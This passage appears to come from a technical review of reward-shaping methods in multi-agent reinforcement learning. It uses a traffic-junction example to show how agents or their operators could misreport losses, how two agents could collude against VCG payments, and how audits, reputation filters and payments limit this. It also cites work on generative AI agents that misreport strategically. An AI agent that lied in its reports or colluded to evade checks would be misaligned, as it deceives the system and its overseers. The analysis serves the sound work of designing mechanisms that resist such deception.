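In PED-DQN, the program determines what each agent reports, so a false report has to come from a fault, an attacker or the agent's operator, who could have a good reason to lie.

Suppose that a release by A causes an actual loss of 3 cars at B and none at C. With γ = 0.9, releasing is worth 6 − 2.7 = 3.3 to the three junctions together and holding is worth 2, so A should release. If B's operator reports a loss of 5, releasing appears worth only 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, so A holds. B avoids its weighted loss of 2.7, but A gives up a gain of 4, and the total falls from 3.3 to 2. Any reported loss above 4.44 would also make A hold.

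B's lie influences A only if it depends on A's action. If B overstated its losses by 2 at every step, A's rewards for releasing and holding would fall equally and A would still release. A could give B's reports less weight, but B could then exaggerate more, and honest neighbours would lose some of their protection.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 work on agents built with generative AI, calls misreporting strategic if it benefits the agent at the expense of the system. B's report fits that definition. The work also describes a test in which one agent has to relay information to another that can't access it directly. B is in a similar position if messages follow network links, because C's reports then reach A only through B. B's operator could then report its own losses truthfully and exaggerate C's.

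### Silence and false messages in DRIVE

Altmann and colleagues analyse what happens when agents don't follow DRIVE's rules, though they ran no experiments with such agents. In their prisoner's dilemma, the exchange eventually swaps a lone defector's payoff of 0 with its victim's −3. If the defector sends no request, or the victim doesn't respond, the defector keeps its 0.

Under Altmann and colleagues' own payoffs, silent defection seems to bring a stable advantage, because the defector receives 0 while mutual cooperation gives each agent only −1. To keep this advantage, the defector must ignore requests as well as send none. Once the victim has come to expect −3, its temporal-difference error returns to about zero and it starts sending requests. If the defector answered truthfully, it would report 0 − (−3) = 3, and subtracting this would reduce its own reward to −3. Altmann and colleagues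 argue that silence brings no stable advantage, because a silent agent also misses the benefits of the exchange, but they accept that neither DRIVE nor any other scheme based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that always defects and never sends requests.

One truthful neighbour is enough to penalise a defector that sends requests. According to Altmann and colleagues, DRIVE can therefore penalise every such defector as long as the compliant agents form a dominating set, meaning that every agent is compliant or has a compliant neighbour. They conclude that the network can tolerate all the other agents being uncooperative.

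Requiring the compliant agents to form a dominating set is slightly too weak. On the line from A to B to C, B alone is a dominating set, but if B defects, it has no compliant neighbour to penalise it. Altmann and colleagues' formula is stricter than the usual definition because it requires every agent, including the compliant ones, to have a compliant neighbour. On the line, B and one of its neighbours would have to comply. In a fully connected network, their analysis also requires two compliant agents, although any one agent is a dominating set.

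False answers are more dangerous than missing ones. DRIVE adds the lowest answer to the agent's reward, so if three honest neighbours answer 0 and a fourth falsely answers −10, the agent loses 10. With an average, it would lose 2.5. Using the lowest answer keeps one harmed neighbour's report from being averaged away, but it also lets one dishonest neighbour set the penalty. Altmann and colleagues call this a fragility of DRIVE, but also suggest that the mechanism still works if most answers are truthful. The example doesn't support that, because DRIVE uses the lowest answer however many others are honest.

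### When being harmed pays

DRIVE also credits the victim, which could make being exploited attractive. In the same prisoner's dilemma, an agent that keeps cooperating with a defector ends up with a shaped reward of 0, compared with −1 when both agents cooperate.

The victim also has little reason to limit the damage. Its shaped reward is its own reward, minus its own average reward, plus the defector's reward. Over a long period the first two terms cancel, so the victim receives the defector's reward however large its own losses are. If B were the victim, it could let its queue grow without a lasting penalty.

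This incentive is an inference from the formula, and no experiment described here has shown agents seeking to be harmed. Agents trained with DRIVE cooperated well in Coins and Harvest, so the incentive did not prevent cooperation there. MATE and PED-DQN avoid the incentive. In MATE, a victim gains a token, but two cooperators gain two tokens each and also have higher payoffs before tokens are added, so cooperation always earns a higher total reward. PED-DQN penalises the agent that did the harm and gives the victim nothing.

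### Checking the reports

Altmann and colleagues suggest random audits of reports as future work. If a lie saves B 2.7 and an inspector checks one report in ten, the fine has to exceed 27 to make lying unprofitable. The inspector also needs a trustworthy measurement of B's queue. Temporal-difference errors are harder to check because they include B's forecasts, so the inspector would need access to B's value network. Late audits are also less informative, because once a false report has taught A to hold, few releases remain to show how much harm A would really do.

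Other agents can sometimes provide the check. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) analyses rewards that score each agent's report against its peers' reports. It proves that such scores can deter lying without changing agents' incentives when they later act. The result requires that all agents report at the same time, before seeing one another's reports, and that no agent's score depends on its own action. The peers must also have relevant information. A junction whose detectors cover the same column of cars can help to check B's report, but it can't confirm a queue that only B's detectors cover.

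A can also estimate B's reward from observed behaviour instead of relying on reports. Mohamed and colleagues, whose agents do this, point out that self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to tell one another their objectives. B could not then lie about its reward, but A would still need B's observations and actions, which B's operator could falsify if it supplies them.

### Reputation filters

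A reputation system gives less influence to agents with a poor record. Raissouni, Bekhti and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation-Filtered Reward Reshaping*, add one to a method much like PED-DQN. Each agent listens only to the four neighbours with the highest reputations, calculated as

reputation = w₁ × average trust + w₂ × (1 / temporal-difference error)

where w₁ and w₂ are weights. The trust score rises when two agents cooperate successfully and falls when they don't. The second part is meant to measure competence, on the grounds that an agent's errors shrink as it learns.

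Raissouni and colleagues tested the method on hunters that had to surround prey while saving energy. With 20 hunters and 19 prey on a 13 × 13 grid, it earned 16% more reward than PED-DQN and 78% more than independent learners. Agents did better when they listened to four neighbours than to two, six, eight or ten. However, the full method also rewards agents for staying close to one another, so the gains can't all be attributed to the filter. A version with only the filter learned faster than a simpler baseline, but the paper describes this baseline inconsistently, once as having no filter and once as using only the neighbours with the lowest errors.

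Raissouni and colleagues cite compromised agents as a reason for the filter, but they did not test any agents that lied. The trust score might not expose a lying agent, because it measures cooperation on the task rather than the accuracy of reports. B could exaggerate its losses while cooperating with its neighbours in every other way.

In a crowded neighbourhood, the competence score would tend to make the filter discard the reports that should produce a penalty. As printed, the formula gives a neighbour with an error of +8 a score of 0.125 and a neighbour with an error of −8 a score of −0.125. If trust is equal, every neighbour that reports a gain therefore ranks above every neighbour that reports a loss. On an ordinary road grid, the filter would discard nothing, because a junction has at most four neighbours.

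Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that choose their ratings out of self-interest. They placed 400 agents on a square lattice, where each agent played social dilemmas with its four neighbours and then rated them. An agent's reputation P, from 0 to 1, is a running average of its ratings and changes its reward r to

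r̃ = βr + (1 − β)Pr

with β between 0 and 1. Each agent learns to give ratings that improve its own payoffs.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.3 for a lone defector and −0.3 for its victim, 98% of agents ended up cooperating when their rewards depended on reputations. When agents could see reputations but their rewards did not depend on them, none cooperated. Self-interested ratings can therefore support cooperation. But in this game both the rater and the group benefit when the rater's neighbours cooperate, whereas in the traffic example B benefits when A holds and the group loses.

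Ren and colleagues also penalised agents for ratings that differed from those of other raters. A small weight on this penalty, 0.2, worked best. In the hardest game compared, a weight of 1 gave the least cooperation, so more agreement did not mean more useful ratings.

The reputation formula would backfire on a traffic network, where a junction's reward is minus its queue and so is never positive. A low reputation multiplies the reward by a smaller number, which reduces losses as well as gains. With β = 0.5, a junction with a queue of 10 cars would receive −10 if its reputation were perfect and −5 if its reputation were zero.

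### Payments that make honesty pay

A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, removes the incentive to lie. Ng and colleagues describe how it works. Each agent reports how much each option is worth to it, and the mechanism chooses the option with the highest reported total. Under the most common version, the Clarke pivot rule, agent i then pays

p_i = (the most the others could have got without agent i) − (what the others get under the chosen option)

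The payment equals the harm that agent i's participation does to everyone else.

In the example where B's true loss is 3, A values releasing at 6 and holding at 2. If B reports truthfully, the mechanism selects release. A pays 2.7, the discounted harm to B, and B pays nothing because its report did not change the decision. If B reports 5, the mechanism selects hold, and B pays the 4 that A gives up.

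| B's reported loss | Decision | Loss from A's cars | B's payment | Total cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (true) | Release | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 5 (false) | Hold | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Lying now leaves B worse off by an extra 1.3. If B's true loss were 5, it would do better to give up 4 than to take a discounted loss of 4.5, so honesty would again be its best choice.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* shows that the VCG payment has the same formula as a difference reward with the agent's absence as the default. In both, the agent cannot influence the subtracted term, so in VCG it cannot lower its payment through that term by making a false report.

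The mechanism needs payments that the operator of B cares about. If the payment is only a number in B's training reward, an operator that controls both the reward and the reports can delete it. Real money would work, and so would an authority that controls how all the agents are trained.

Honesty is the best choice for each agent acting alone, but two agents can cheat together. Suppose B and C both report a loss of 5. After discounting, these losses are 4.5 and 4.05, and either one would be enough to trigger a hold. Removing either report would not change the decision, so neither agent incurs a penalty. B avoids its loss, and A still loses 4.

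On a real network, decisions also affect later ones. *Pessimism meets VCG* (2022) extends the payments to problems with many steps by replacing the value of a single option with the expected return of a policy. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022) gives a short proof that agents still can't gain by lying. An agent's return after its payment equals the true total return of the chosen policy minus a term the agent can't affect. If the agent reports honestly, the mechanism chooses the policy with the highest total, so a false report can't raise the agent's return. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes an earlier mechanism with the same property for problems that continue indefinitely with discounting.

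The proof holds only if the mechanism finds the best policy for all agents together, and calculating each agent's payment also requires the best policy for all the others. For 100 junctions, that means solving 101 network-wide control problems. Deep reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find the best policy for any of them, and an error in either part of the payment can make lying profitable again. The proof that an honest agent never ends up with a negative return also holds only if rewards are not negative, but a junction's reward is minus its queue. In the example, B told the truth and still lost 2.7, so its operator might not want to take part.

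Ng and colleagues also describe tradable permits, which don't require an authority to know the price of harm. The authority issues a fixed number of permits, each allowing one unit of harm, and the agents trade them. If A needed a permit to release its traffic, it would pay up to 4 for it, while B would pay up to 2.7 to stop A from getting it. A would therefore get the permit and release its traffic, as it should. In theory, trading is efficient if the authority allocates all the permits and trading costs nothing. The authority still has to choose the number of permits and check how many cars each junction sends.
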